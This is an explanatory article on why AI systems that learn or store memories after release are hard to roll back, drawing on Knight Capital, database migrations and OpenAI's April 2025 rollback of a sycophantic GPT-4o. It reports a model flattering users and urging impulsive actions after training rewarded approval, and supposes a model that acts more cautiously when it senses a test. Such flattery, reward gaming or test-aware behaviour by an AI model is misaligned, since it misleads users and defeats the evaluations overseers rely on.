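# Continual Learning, Persistent Memory and the Rollback of AI Systems

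## What a known good version is, and what can change after release

Rollback means returning a running system to an earlier saved version. When a new software release crashes or loses orders, engineers often restore the previous release and look for the fault afterwards. Companies that run AI systems do the same when a model misbehaves. Rollback works only if they still have a known good version, which is an earlier state of the whole system that somebody saved, tested and judged acceptable.

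Continual learning and persistent memory both make a known good version harder to keep. Continual learning updates a model from new experience after release, without retraining it from scratch. Persistent memory stores information about users and past tasks outside the model and feeds it back in later sessions. Either way, the system changes during use without anyone deciding to release a new version.

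### The frozen model

A large language model is essentially a very long list of numbers, called weights, that determine how it responds to any input. The weights start out random, and a training program adjusts them using an enormous body of text until the outputs are good enough. A checkpoint is a saved copy of the weights at one moment.

The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break* (2026) describes the usual life of a model as train, freeze, evaluate, deploy. Freezing means that developers stop changing the weights once training is finished, including the late rounds of training on human feedback that teach the model to refuse harmful requests. Testers then evaluate the same fixed model that is released to the public. After release, the model does not learn from its conversations with users, even over months. When an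 assistant seems to remember someone, as Transformer's *Teaching AI to learn* explains, the software has looked up stored chat information in a separate database. Developers replace a model in discrete steps, by collecting feedback, training a successor, testing it and switching over.

Under this arrangement, rollback is almost trivial. The company still has the old checkpoint, because its servers were running it until recently, and the old test results still apply because the checkpoint's weights haven't changed. Users' work since the update isn't stored in the weights, so restoring the old checkpoint doesn't discard any of it. Outsiders have to take some of this on trust because, as the Initiative concedes, labs disclose little about how often they update the models behind a product.

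### Five layers

The weights are only one of five layers that can change after release. An adapter is a small set of extra weights, trained for one customer or task, that an operator loads on top of a shared base model. Memory is the store of notes about users and past tasks. The scaffold is the software around the model: instructions, tools, stored skills and workflow rules. The outside world is everything the system touches or depends on, from databases and other companies' interfaces to its users' habits. When an agent merges code, sends a message or deletes a record, that external effect remains in the outside world.

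Write W, A, M, C and E for weights, adapters, memory, scaffold and outside world. The state of the system at time t is

S_t = (W_t, A_t, M_t, C_t, E_t)

The release tests ran on S_0, with all five parts together, so S_0 is what the operator knows to be good. Restoring only the weights at time t produces

(W_0, A_t, M_t, C_t, E_t)

and this is neither S_0 nor S_t. If each layer can be in its old or its new state, there are 32 combinations. The operator has tested one of them and has watched one other in service.

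TianPan.co's *Why Rolling Back an AI Feature Is Harder Than Rolling Back Code*, a practitioner's post, lists models, prompts, tools and retrieved documents as parts that change version separately, and warns that reverting one of them creates "a hybrid that may have never been tested". Many untested hybrids work well, but the operator has no evidence that a particular one will, beyond a guess that the parts don't interact much. Lawinski's *Keeping AI on Track After Deployment* notes that a workflow can also start to misbehave while its model stays the same, if somebody alters the forms it reads, the data it draws on or the systems it is connected to.

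A hypothetical retailer deploys a customer-support agent on a base model rented from an AI lab. On day 0, the retailer tests all five layers together and is satisfied. By day 90, all five have changed, mostly for sensible reasons.

| Layer | Day 0 | Day 90 | After restoring only W_0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weights | The release the retailer tested | The lab's newer release | Back to day 0 |
| Adapter | Trained on last year's support tickets | Retrained on top of the newer weights | Corrections meant for different weights |
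| Memory | Empty | Notes on 40,000 customers, plus a note that anyone who threatens a chargeback gets a refund | The refund note still applies |
| Scaffold | Refund limit of 50 dollars | Limit of 200 dollars, new order-number format, six stored skills | Old model, tools it has never used |
| Outside world | Returns within 30 days | Returns within 60 days, 1,100 refunds paid, staff no longer check small claims | Unchanged |

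On day 90 an accountant finds that the agent has paid refunds to people who never bought anything. The retailer suspects the newer model, so it gets the old weights, W_0, back from the lab and restores them. The refunds continue because the memory note causes them, and the old model follows the note too. If the refunds had stopped, the retailer might have ended its investigation with the note still in memory, where it could cause the same problem under the next model.

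If the retailer restores everything it controls, the result is (W_0, A_0, M_0, C_0, E_90), which is better but still isn't S_0. The old refund tool sends order numbers in a format that the warehouse no longer accepts. The old instructions give a 30-day return window, while the website gives 60 days. The notes on 40,000 customers are gone, including open complaints. Memory was empty on day 0, so restoring it is a reset, which clears accumulated state and starts again from empty or default settings. A copy from day 30 would have kept a month of notes. The refunds also stay paid, and the retailer can only take a compensating action, a new action that offsets one it cannot undo, such as writing to the customers to ask for the money back. The retailer's staff have changed too. According to TianPan.co, people who gave up a manual step because the AI handled it may not notice the gap after a rollback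 until something breaks downstream.

### Five conditions for going back

The retailer's trouble comes down to five conditions, and a clean rollback needs all of them.

1. Somebody saved an earlier version. Frozen weights meet this condition almost by default. Memory often fails it, because a database that an agent overwrites in place holds only its latest contents unless someone takes copies.
2. The saved version is complete. For an agent it has to include the agent state, that is, the memory, scaffold settings and unfinished work that the agent carries from one session to the next, and all of it has to date from the same moment. Weights from day 0 with memory from day 40 make another hybrid.
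3. Somebody knows that it was good. If the refund note entered memory on day 31, the copy from day 45 contains it. The retailer has to date the fault before it can choose a copy, and it needs test results for the copy it chooses.
4. It still fits what surrounds it. The day-0 scaffold fails here on the order-number format alone.
5. Reverting is affordable. The price includes whatever the system has usefully learned since, along with the disruption to people who have adapted to it.

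These conditions conflict. An older copy is more likely to predate the fault and to have been tested thoroughly, but it is poorly suited to current use, and going back to it discards more. Going back to a recent copy discards less, but it is harder to be sure that the copy is good. Saving more often helps only to the extent that the operator can test the saved copies. Continual learning causes the most difficulty here because it makes the weights, so far the easy layer to roll back, change every day.

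### Catastrophic forgetting

A neural network stores information across shared weights, with no separate blocks for French and arithmetic. Training on new material shifts the weights to reduce error on that material, which also alters everything else they encode.

A line of algebra shows when this does damage. Let g_new be the gradient of the error on the new material (the direction in which that error rises fastest) and g_old the gradient of the error on what the model already did well. A training step of small size η moves the weights from W to W − η·g_new, which changes the old error by −η(g_old · g_new), to a first approximation. If the product g_old · g_new is positive, the old skill improves too. If it is negative, the old error rises, and nothing in the procedure corrects this because the old material is no longer among the training examples.

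Researchers call this loss of earlier abilities catastrophic forgetting. Michael McCloskey and Neal Cohen described it in small networks in 1989, under the name catastrophic interference. One standard remedy is replay, in which developers mix old examples in with the new ones so that the gradient on the old examples, g_old, contributes to the update again. Another is to freeze the base model and train only an adapter.

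Safety training is old material in this sense. The patterns that make a model refuse a dangerous request are stored in the same weights that later learning updates, which the Initiative describes as a missing firewall. Live use may contain few examples of well-judged refusals, so little in it reinforces the behaviour. If the updates reward user satisfaction, their gradients may directly conflict with safety training, since users who push back on a refusal are usually happier when the model gives in. Ordinary fine-tuning, which is further training of a finished model on a narrower set of data, provides some evidence for the general worry. Stephanie Chan's 2025 conference talk *What happens after we solve continual learning?*, which she updated in February 2026, cites a finding that fine-tuning on harmless, commonly used datasets can degrade a model's safety behaviour. Experiments on agents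 that learn from their own work have measured similar losses.

Sources disagree about how serious forgetting still is. Chan calls it less of an issue now, because large models have more capacity and developers have replay and adapters. Transformer says it is no less inevitable in modern language models than in the toy networks of the 1980s, and mentions some evidence that larger models may forget more. Both can be right, since replay and adapters work for modest, supervised updates, but neither has yet prevented serious forgetting in a general-purpose model over years of unsupervised updates.

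Continual learning has got further in narrow systems. *Predictive maintenance in manufacturing* (Feuerriegel, 2026) tested it on five years of maintenance data from Bosch, where 25 product configurations came into production one after another and the model had to learn each without losing the earlier ones. Cost-related indicators were more than 40% lower than with the alternatives, which included plain fine-tuning and a separate model for each configuration. The reason for using continual learning was that Bosch's machines produce too much sensor data for the company to keep it all and retrain repeatedly. A firm in that position cannot rebuild last year's model from last year's data, so it can restore the old model only if it saved the checkpoint.

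### Tests that expire

The third condition, that somebody knows the version was good, depends on testing. The Initiative's central argument is that continual learning removes what makes pre-release tests informative. Suppose a government safety institute tests a developer's model M and writes a report before M is released to the public. The report is useful because people use the same model that the institute tested. If M keeps learning after release, users get M′, then M″, and the report describes a system that is no longer in use.

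The post illustrates this with an imaginary coding assistant, CodeBot, which passes its tests and then updates its weights each time a user accepts, rejects or corrects a suggestion. Over six months it learns about exploits from security researchers who discuss vulnerabilities for legitimate reasons. It also learns that people who object to a refusal mostly have a good reason, so it refuses less. It might come to behave more cautiously whenever a conversation resembles a test, in which case new tests would not measure its usual behaviour. These changes are examples of drift, a change in behaviour through ordinary learning or accumulation without any deliberate release, and they can happen without an attacker. The examples are thought experiments without measurements, though each mechanism is plausible given how such updates work.

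When a model keeps learning after release, its documentation goes out of date along with its tests. A model card, the published summary of a model's abilities, limits and test results, describes the model at one point in time. Version numbers also mean little when a model changes gradually over many conversations, because no natural boundary separates one version from the next.

Chan gives two reasons why repeating the tests after release is difficult. Current evaluations cost too much to run continually, and repeated tests can enter the learning signal, so that the model adapts to the tests themselves. In one of her hypothetical scenarios, every Fortune 500 company has its own model, updated every minute, which would produce 720,000 new versions a day. She sees some promise in cheap classifiers that monitor a system's activity while it runs, and in metamorphic testing, which checks that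 an answer stays the same under a change that shouldn't matter. For example, a self-driving car should obey traffic laws both at night and during the day, even after the laws themselves have changed. According to Chan, nobody has applied either method to continual learning yet.

The argument is weaker against a developer who treats continual learning as a very fast release cycle, saving a checkpoint every few hours and testing each one before releasing it. Cursor, which makes a code editor, already retrains its coding models every few hours on data from live use. This approach produces plenty of fixed versions to test, and the dispute is then over how thorough a test a company can afford to run several times a day.

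The Initiative also says that an operator can delete a harmful document from memory, whereas removing a harmful pattern from the weights is "brain surgery" that nobody knows how to do reliably. That is true of selective repair, but a developer can restore an entire earlier checkpoint if it was saved. Doing so discards everything the model has learned since, good and bad. Much therefore depends on how often the developer saved checkpoints and whether tests can identify which ones came before the harmful change.

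### Learning in the weights, late 2026

The best-known demonstration that a language model can direct its own weight updates is SEAL, a system from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology described in *Self-Adapting Language Models* (Zweiger, Pari and colleagues, 2025). SEAL has two nested loops. In the inner loop, the model receives new material and writes a "self-edit" made up of training examples, training settings or both. A conventional fine-tuning step applies the edit to the weights through an adapter, and the updated model takes a test. The outer loop uses the test results as a reward to train the model to write more helpful edits.

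In the text experiments, a model with 7 billion weights was given a passage and later answered questions about it with the passage removed. It answered 32.7% correctly before any update. Training on the raw passage raised this only to 33.5%. Training on notes raised it to 39.7% when the model wrote them without practice in the outer loop, 46.3% when OpenAI's much larger GPT-4.1 wrote them, and 47.0% when SEAL wrote them. When the model had to learn 200 passages in a single run, SEAL scored 43.8%, still ahead of the other methods.

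The other test used abstract grid puzzles and a model with 1 billion weights. The model solved none of the puzzles from examples alone. It succeeded with 20% of its self-edits before the outer loop and 72.5% after, compared with 100% for settings chosen by people. The 100% was guaranteed, because the researchers had chosen puzzles they knew the model could solve under the best settings. There were eight test puzzles, with five attempts each. An October 2026 column in Mint, an Indian newspaper, accurately reported that the model went from solving no puzzles to over 70%, but didn't mention how the puzzles were chosen.

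A small experiment near the end of the paper is more relevant to rollback. Most of the tests applied each edit in isolation, but this one applied edits one after another. Accuracy on earlier passages gradually declined, though it didn't collapse. SEAL's reward took no account of what the model forgot. Each edit also took 30 to 45 seconds to evaluate, which is slow for a system that learns from millions of conversations.

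Inc. Russia described a later method from Georgia Tech, Synapse, that trained invented news events into existing models and beat a leading alternative by 10 points on one model and 25 on another. Looking facts up in an outside database still did better for exact figures, and the tests took place in a controlled setting, without a running update service. The Rio Times' *Preprint Says AI Model Rewrote Own Weights* (2026), the product of an automated newsroom, reported that researchers at six American universities had an open model with 27 billion weights edit some of those weights directly, without a training step. In eight sessions it submitted three edits and withdrew five. The best edit raised accuracy on unseen maths problems from 57.2% to 63.8%. Smaller models in the same family made no edit or broke themselves. Every session started from the original weights, so neither gains nor damage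 accumulate. The researchers say a person can read such an edit and undo it like a tracked change in software, and they want a person to confirm each self-edited model before anyone uses it.

Transformer reports that Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic, said in August 2025 that continual learning might be less difficult than it seems, and that Sholto Douglas, a researcher there, predicted it would be solved "in a satisfying way" in 2026. In February 2026 Amodei told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that he saw a good chance of solving it within a year or two. He thought most of the economic value would arrive without it, since a model can read an entire codebase into its context, the text it can use at one time, and skip the months a new employee needs. Patel answered that code is unusual because the codebase is itself a written memory, which most jobs lack. He was still unpersuaded by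 August, when the Dwarkesh Podcast's *8 Predictions for the Era of Continual Learning* compared an AI that leaves notes for its next session to a line of beginners learning the saxophone, each of whom gets one lesson and the previous student's notes. If Amodei is right, companies can leave weights frozen for some time and lose little, but if Patel is right, they will be under commercial pressure to update weights after release as soon as the methods allow.

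Douglas's year is nearly over, and a limited search of news coverage from September to December 2026 found no general-purpose frontier model documented to learn from use in its weights. Labs disclose little about updates, so this does not show that none exists. The Initiative wrote in January 2026 that continual learning at scale had not reached frontier models. In October, the column in Mint still described released weights as static, but called it only a matter of time before labs ship models that learn. Companies do advertise memory. When Meta released Muse Wonder in October, Griffin (2026), in *Meta says new Muse model reaches AI frontier after aggressive push*, quoted Meta's AI chief, Alexandr Wang, as saying that the model could carry information across "days, weeks, months", and reported nothing about weights that change with use.

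## Software precedents: Knight Capital's failed reversal and one-way database changes

Software companies were rolling back programs for decades before language models were deployed, and they learned that an old version can fail because of changes around it. On 1 August 2012, a faulty software release at Knight Capital, a New Jersey stockbroker that handled about a tenth of all trading in listed American shares, led in under an hour to trades that cost the firm more than $460 million. While the fault was still live, Knight's engineers undid part of the release and made the problem worse.

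### Knight Capital, 1 August 2012

The fullest account is *Order Instituting Administrative and Cease-and-Desist Proceedings* (2013) by the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates American stock markets. Knight settled the case without admitting or denying the SEC's findings.

The fault was in SMARS, an automated router that sent orders to stock exchanges. Other parts of Knight's platform passed SMARS a "parent" order, say to buy 1,000 shares, and SMARS sent smaller "child" orders until it had bought all 1,000. An old feature called Power Peg worked this way too, with a counter that stopped it once the parent order was complete. Knight stopped using Power Peg in 2003 but left its code on the servers. In 2005 programmers moved the counter earlier in the SMARS code and did not retest Power Peg. From then on, Power Peg would have kept sending child orders indefinitely if switched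 on.

In July 2012 Knight was preparing for a New York Stock Exchange programme for small investors' orders, due to start on 1 August. The new code was meant to replace Power Peg, and it reused Power Peg's flag, a yes-or-no marker on each order, so that "yes" would now mean "use the new programme" instead of "use Power Peg". Starting on 27 July, Knight copied the new code to its eight SMARS servers in stages, and a technician missed one of them. Nobody checked the work, and no written procedure required a check.

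On 1 August, orders arrived with the flag set to yes. Seven servers handled them correctly. The eighth still had Power Peg, which kept sending child orders. Another part of Knight's system had registered that the parent orders were complete, but that information never reached SMARS. From 212 parent orders, SMARS made 4 million trades in about 45 minutes. Knight ended up with about $3.5 billion of unwanted shares and had mistakenly sold about $3.15 billion of others. Before the market opened at 9:30, an internal system had sent staff 97 e-mails with the error "Power Peg disabled", but these were not designed as alerts and nobody acted on them.

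Knight had no procedure for an incident like this, so its technology staff searched for the fault while SMARS went on trading. In one attempt to fix it, they removed the new code from the seven servers where it was working. Those servers still contained the old Power Peg code, and incoming orders with the flag set to yes now triggered it there as well. The SEC does not say when this happened or how much of the loss it caused.

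The engineers carried out the rollback correctly. They restored software that had apparently run for years without trouble, because no order activated its unused Power Peg code. That record was evidence only about the old code with the old orders. By 1 August the orders had changed, and removing the new code did not change them back. In terms of the five layers, Knight combined an old scaffold with a new outside world without having tested them together.

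Disconnecting SMARS from the market would have stopped the trading at once, and the SEC faulted Knight for giving its staff no clear guidance on when to do so. Copying the new code to the eighth server would have fixed the cause. The SEC also thought a second technician's check could have prevented the episode. Knight had already lost nearly $7.5 million in October 2011, when one of its trading desks kept using test data after a weekend disaster-recovery exercise and quoted prices based on it on Monday morning. The firm had responded with narrow fixes to that system.

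The August loss pushed Knight to the edge of bankruptcy, as the Los Angeles Times reported in *Knight Capital’s massive trading error results in $12-million SEC fine* (2013). The fine came from the first enforcement action under a rule on brokers' access to markets, according to the SEC's press release (2013).

### Why stored data makes a change one-way

Knight's old code would have been safe again as soon as the flagged orders stopped. Stored data causes a longer-lasting problem, because after a rollback the old program has to read whatever the new one saved. Amazon's engineers call a change that they can't easily reverse a one-way door. In *Ensuring rollback safety during deployments*, published by Amazon's cloud-computing business, AWS, Sandeep Pokkunuri writes that the most common reason a rollback isn't possible is a change of protocol, meaning the format in which programs store or exchange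 data. For example, if a new version compresses files before saving them, the old version can't read those files.

Microsoft's *Advocating for Uptime* (2026) uses a simpler case, a customer table whose Name column has to be split into FirstName and LastName. Suppose an online shop makes this change in one step. On Monday at 11 p.m. it takes a backup. At midnight it adds the two columns, fills them in from Name and installs a new program that reads and writes only the new columns. The old column stays in the table, unused. On Tuesday Ruth Weller changes her surname to Lang, and a new customer, Tomas Brandt, opens an account. On Wednesday morning the shop discovers that the new program miscalculates delivery charges, so it reinstalls the old one.

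| Customer | Name | FirstName | LastName | What the old program shows | After restoring Monday's backup |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Joan Pike, no change | Joan Pike | Joan | Pike | Correct name | Correct name |
| Ruth Lang, formerly Weller | Ruth Weller | Ruth | Lang | Her former name | Her former name; the change is lost |
| Tomas Brandt, joined Tuesday | (empty) | Tomas | Brandt | No name | No account |

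The old program is the same one the shop tested, and it runs without an error message, but it reads a column that nobody has updated since Monday night. If the shop had deleted the Name column, the old program would have crashed on its first request. That would arguably be better, because staff would have noticed straight away.

Monday's backup matches the old program, but restoring it deletes all of Tuesday's orders, payments and returns, including those that have nothing to do with names. Brandt's payment is among them, so the shop no longer has any record of him even though it has taken his money.

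The shop could also write a short conversion that joins the two new columns back into Name. This works because joining names is easy, but splitting them is harder, and Microsoft warns about compound surnames and single-word names. Its sample code cuts at the first space, so Mary Ann Pike becomes "Mary" and "Ann Pike". Some conversions can't be reversed. If the new version shortens addresses to fit a smaller field, the missing text is lost unless somebody kept a copy.

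Software versions can also conflict when no data is stored. Pokkunuri describes two servers that each send a signal every five seconds to show that they are running, and close the connection if the other's signal is late. A new version changes the interval to ten seconds by editing one number in the code. While the two versions run side by side, the old servers keep cutting off the new ones, so neither continuing the upgrade nor reversing it is safe.

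### Keeping the old form beside the new

The usual remedy is to let both forms exist for a while. Programmers call it parallel change, or expand and contract, and Santos, in *Parallel Change (Or Expand, Migrate, and Contract)*, credits the idea to Joshua Kerievsky, who explained it in a talk in 2010. Microsoft's version has six phases:

1. Add FirstName and LastName, and leave them empty. The existing program ignores them.
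2. Install a program that writes both forms on every change but still reads Name.
3. Fill in the new columns for existing customers, in small batches so that the work doesn't hold up live traffic.
4. Switch to reading the new columns, and keep writing both forms.
5. Stop writing Name, but leave the column in place.
6. Check that no report, export or scheduled job still uses Name, then delete it.

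Until the end of phase 4, the shop can reinstall the original program without losing anything, because Name is still up to date. Microsoft calls the deletion in phase 6 the irreversible step, but returning to the original program becomes difficult in phase 5, when new customers stop getting a Name.

Writing both forms is easy to get wrong. Microsoft's sample code for phase 2, run as printed, builds Name from the first and last names already on record before storing the new ones. Name would always be one edit behind, and the old program would still show Ruth Lang as Ruth Weller. The method is also slow. GitHub (2021), the code-hosting company, said its changes to database structure often take weeks.

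Amazon does something similar in two releases. Suppose version 1 of a program reads and writes data in the XML format, and the company wants to move to JSON. Version 2 reads both formats but still writes XML. Version 3 writes JSON. Engineers can go back from version 3 to version 2, or from 2 to 1 if they haven't installed version 3. They can't go from 3 to 1, because version 1 can't read the JSON that version 3 has saved. Amazon therefore waits between the two releases, usually for a few days, until it is confident that it won't need version 1 again. Pokkunuri also confirms that every server has received version 2 before releasing version 3, the check that Knight skipped.

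Amazon also tests rollbacks. Its engineers install a new version on half of the test servers, then on all of them, and then roll it back while simulated traffic runs. They started using several servers for this after a test environment with one server per service missed a fault. Two versions run at the same time during a real release, but they had never done so in that environment.

### Change logs and point-in-time recovery

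Parallel change protects against a bad program but doesn't help when somebody deletes the data itself. Many databases keep a log of changes, from which an operator can rebuild past states. *Continuous Archiving and Point-in-Time Recovery (PITR)*, part of the documentation for the widely used free database PostgreSQL, describes the procedure. The operator takes a full copy, called the base backup, and from then on stores every file of the log. After an accident, the operator restores the base backup and replays the logged changes in order, stopping at any chosen moment. If someone empties every table by mistake, the operator can stop the replay just before the mistake, as interdb.jp's *Online Backup and Point-In-Time Recovery (PITR)* explains.

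Let D_0 be the base backup and c_1, c_2 and so on the logged changes. The database after change k is then

D_k = c_k(… c_2(c_1(D_0)) …)

The operator can choose any k, and so can restore the shop's customer table as it stood at any minute of Tuesday. That would help a lot if an employee had wiped the table on Tuesday evening. It doesn't help the old program, because replaying Tuesday's changes recreates Tuesday's data in the new format.

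PostgreSQL's replay can only restore the whole database, and stopping before change k discards every later change, including the good ones. The log doesn't cover the database's configuration files, which need their own backups. The operator has to set up backups and log archiving in advance, because PostgreSQL normally reuses old log files. A long log takes time to replay, so frequent base backups make recovery faster. Developers can keep the same kind of log for an agent's memory.

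### Compensating actions

In the 1980s, database researchers worked on how to undo one change while keeping later ones. A database transaction is a group of changes that takes effect completely or not at all. *A Formal Approach to Recovery by Compensating Transactions* (Korth, Levy and Silberschatz, 1990) explains that if a second transaction has read data that the first one wrote, undoing the first means undoing the second too, and then any that relied on the second. This chain can grow uncontrollably. Databases usually avoid the problem by hiding unfinished work from other transactions, which is impractical when the work lasts for hours or days.

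*Sagas* (Garcia-Molina and Salem, 1987) proposed breaking a long transaction into a series of short ones and letting other transactions run in between. The database guarantees that either the whole series finishes or compensating transactions make up for the part that did. An online shop might take payment, reserve stock and then book a courier. If no courier is available, the shop releases the stock and refunds the payment. But other customers may already have seen that the item was out of stock and bought it elsewhere, which the compensating transactions cannot undo.

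Compensation therefore aims at an acceptable state, which may differ from the state that would have existed without the mistake. Korth and colleagues give the example of a customer who returns goods. The original sale may have prompted the store to reorder from its supplier and add the customer to a mailing list. A programmer has to decide, based on the store's policy, whether to cancel the order, whether to remove the name, and whether to give a refund or only store credit.

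Arithmetic shows when compensation is exact. Suppose a bank credits an account holding B dollars with 100 dollars by mistake, the customer then deposits 30, and the bank takes back the 100. The account holds B + 30, as if nothing had gone wrong. Now suppose that the bank adds 5% interest in place of the deposit. After the bank takes back the 100, the account holds

1.05 × (B + 100) − 100 = 1.05B + 5

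and the customer is 5 dollars ahead. The deposit and the correction give the same result in either order, so they commute, while the interest and the correction do not. To be exact, the bank has to take back 105 dollars, and it can work that out only if it knows what happened to the money in between. Korth and colleagues use this idea of commuting operations, and they judge a compensation by comparing its outcome with a hypothetical history in which the mistaken transaction never ran. There is still no standard theory of the subject, according to the survey *Recovery within Long Running Transactions*.

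### Fixing forward

Sometimes the least harmful course is to leave the new version in place and repair it, which engineers call fixing, rolling or failing forward. GitHub did this in October 2018. Its databases on the US West Coast had been accepting users' changes for nearly 40 minutes when engineers began working out how to return control to the East Coast, as the technical publisher Packt recounts. A simple switch back would have discarded those changes, so the engineers kept them and accepted a longer outage. GitHub's *October 21 post-incident analysis* (2018) reports 24 hours and 11 minutes of degraded service. GitHub lost no user data, though staff were still reconciling a few seconds of database writes by hand more than a week later.

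GitHub chose to fix forward to preserve 40 minutes of work that it could identify exactly. The longer a system runs after a fault, the more new work a rollback would discard, and the stronger the case for fixing forward, even if the old version is intact.

### How far the comparison with AI holds

A model with frozen weights is like a program that stores nothing. In its guidance on moving to the cloud, AWS claims near-instant rollback with no data loss for such stateless systems, and lists managing state as a drawback of the method. Its service for running machine-learning models works on the same principle. An operator can shift requests to a new model gradually, and the service can roll back automatically if problems appear, according to AWS's *Deployment guardrails for updating models in production*.

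The other layers of an AI system also have close software parallels. The retailer's day-0 scaffold failed on a new order-number format much as Knight's old code failed on the reused flag. An agent's memory is stored data, so backups and logs work for it with the same limits as for other data. When an agent deletes records from a live database, its operator has the same remedies as if a person had deleted them.

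The parallel does not hold for behaviour that a model has learned. SMARS had a one-sentence requirement, to stop once the customer's order was complete, and the SEC noted that Knight had no control comparing the orders leaving SMARS with those entering it. Investigators could later identify the function that programmers had moved in 2005. AWS advises teams deciding whether to roll back or wait for a fix to compare the source code and libraries of the two releases. Subtracting one model checkpoint from another gives billions of small differences, none of which individually corresponds to a rule such as "ask for a receipt before paying a refund". Nor can anyone write down everything the model ought to do, so the operator has to compare samples of its answers. AWS's *OPS06-BP04 Automate testing and rollback* recommends an automatic return to a "previous known good state" when a test fails, but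 for a model, such a test covers only the questions somebody thought to include.

The difference is partly one of degree. Pokkunuri warns that subtle changes are hard to spot by reading code, which is why Amazon runs upgrade and downgrade tests. Knight's programmers could have read the Power Peg code at any time in seven years and evidently didn't. Still, an engineer who finds a faulty line of code can correct it and leave the rest alone. Fixing a model forward usually means training it further, which risks catastrophic forgetting.

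Logs carry over to weights only in part. A developer who has kept a checkpoint and every later training example, in order, can replay the training and stop just before a harmful example, at least approximately. Removing one example from the middle is harder. Training step k moves the weights from W_{k−1} to

W_k = W_{k−1} − η·g_k(W_{k−1})

where the gradient g_k depends on the weights at that moment. Adding η·g_k back at the end cancels the step itself but leaves its influence on every gradient that followed, just as taking back 100 dollars left 5 in the account. To get the weights that would have emerged without the example, the developer has to rerun all the later training, and for that the later examples must still exist, which they may not at a firm like Bosch.

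## GPT-4o in 2025: reverting a model whose weights were frozen

In April 2025 OpenAI rolled back GPT-4o, a language model that had run in ChatGPT since May 2024. It did so in the ordinary way, by putting the model's previous weights back into service. OpenAI updated GPT-4o from time to time under the same name, and the weights stayed frozen between updates.

The April 2025 update made GPT-4o sycophantic, meaning it flattered people and agreed with them when it shouldn't have. OpenAI published two accounts of what went wrong. Simon Willison (2025), a software developer who blogs about language models, found the first "relatively thin" but compared the second, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (OpenAI, 2025), to a good postmortem of a service outage. Most of the detail comes from the second account.

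### The update of 24 April

To make an update, OpenAI first fine-tunes a base model on examples of good answers and then uses reinforcement learning. The model writes answers to a prompt, reward signals score them, and training makes the higher-scoring answers more likely. The signals include whether an answer is correct, whether it is safe and whether users like it. How much each signal counts affects how the updated model behaves.

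The April update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down votes on ChatGPT's answers, along with changes meant to make better use of memory and fresher data. OpenAI's early assessment was that these changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy, and that the votes probably amplified the shift because people sometimes favour agreeable answers. Its first account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, gave a simpler explanation, that OpenAI had focused too much on short-term feedback. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* describes the general problem as one of answers that exploit quirks in the people rating them, and so look preferable without being better.

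Each change had looked beneficial alone. Invented numbers show how that can happen. Suppose an honest answer scores 8 on the main signal and 5 with users, while a flattering answer scores 6 and 9. If user approval makes up a share u of the total, the totals are

honest: 8(1 − u) + 5u = 8 − 3u

flattering: 6(1 − u) + 9u = 6 + 3u

The flattering answer scores higher than the honest one once u exceeds one third. A change that raises u from 0 to 0.2 leaves the honest answer ahead by 7.4 to 6.6, and so does a second change of the same size when tested alone. Together, the two changes raise u to 0.4, and the flattering answer scores higher, by 7.2 to 6.8.

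OpenAI also tests the combined model before launch. Its automated evaluations mostly looked good, but none of those required for launch measured sycophancy. The company then ran an A/B test, in which a small number of users tried the new model and seemed to like it. Such tests count thumbs-up votes among other measures, so this one partly measured what the new training signal rewarded, and a model trained to please users was likely to do well on it.

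The remaining check was human judgement. Experienced staff talk to each new model before OpenAI releases it. None of them flagged sycophancy by name, and some were more concerned about a change in tone and style, but some said the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off. OpenAI weighed this impression against the favourable numbers and released the model, which it later called the wrong decision.

The release began on Thursday 24 April and finished on Friday. OpenAI expected the change to be subtle and did not announce it. The company watched the results over the weekend, and by Sunday it was clear that something was wrong. Late that night engineers edited the system prompt, the standing instructions that ChatGPT gives the model with every conversation, and this quickly reduced the flattery. On Monday 28 April they began a full rollback to the previous GPT-4o, which took about 24 hours because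 OpenAI wanted to keep the service stable and avoid causing new problems. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time. Users had the sycophantic version for roughly three to five days, depending on when the rollback reached them.

### What the rollback restored

OpenAI met most of the conditions for a clean rollback without any special effort. It still had the old weights, and it knew when the fault began because the behaviour arrived with a single release. The rest of ChatGPT can't have changed much in five days, so the old model was still compatible with it. OpenAI also lost little by going back, since it gave up only the update's intended improvements, which it could attempt again.

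It is less certain that the earlier version was good. Part of the evidence for it came from the same evaluations that had missed the sycophancy in the new version. The better evidence was that hundreds of millions of people had been using it without a comparable outcry. OpenAI had been discussing the risk of sycophancy in GPT-4o for some time before April. *The surprise deprecation of GPT-4o for ChatGPT consumers* (Willison, 2025) quotes OpenAI's admission, made that summer, that the model had sometimes failed to recognise signs of delusion or emotional dependency. The rollback restored a better version than the one it removed, but OpenAI claimed only that the restored version's responses were "more balanced".

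ChatGPT stores its memories of users separately from the model, so the rollback also left those in place. OpenAI said user memory had made the sycophancy worse in some cases, though it had no evidence that memory increased it broadly. It didn't explain how, but a model with more information about a user has more to agree with.

The remark concerns how memory affected the faulty model, but a rollback also raises the question of how the faulty model affected memory. Suppose that on 26 April someone told ChatGPT about a plan to leave a steady job and sell an untested product. The model called the plan brilliant, and ChatGPT stored a note that the user had a strong business idea and was committed to it. As with the retailer's refund note, the older model would still read this note after the rollback and might well accept it as true.

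OpenAI doesn't mention removing or checking such memories in either post. It may have done so quietly, or decided that a few days of notes weren't worth the trouble, but they most likely stayed. Deleting everything ChatGPT stored between 24 and 29 April would have been crude, because most of it was presumably harmless and some of it useful, such as a note about an allergy. To pick out the notes that flattery had shaped, OpenAI would have had to read them.

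In the five-layer notation, leaving out adapters, the rollback produced (W_0, M_t, C_t, E_t). The scaffold may also have been new, since OpenAI listed further changes to its system prompts among its next steps and did not say whether it had withdrawn Sunday night's edit. Saved chats remained too, so anyone who reopened a conversation from that weekend gave the old model several flattering answers to continue from. OpenAI had listed urging impulsive actions among the update's faults, and changing the weights could not reverse actions people had already taken.

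The rollback still worked because the cause was in the weights, the fault lasted only days, and the old model was apparently robust enough to run with slightly different memories and instructions. If the faulty version had run for a year, the notes it left would have been harder to ignore.

### August 2025: users ask for the old model back

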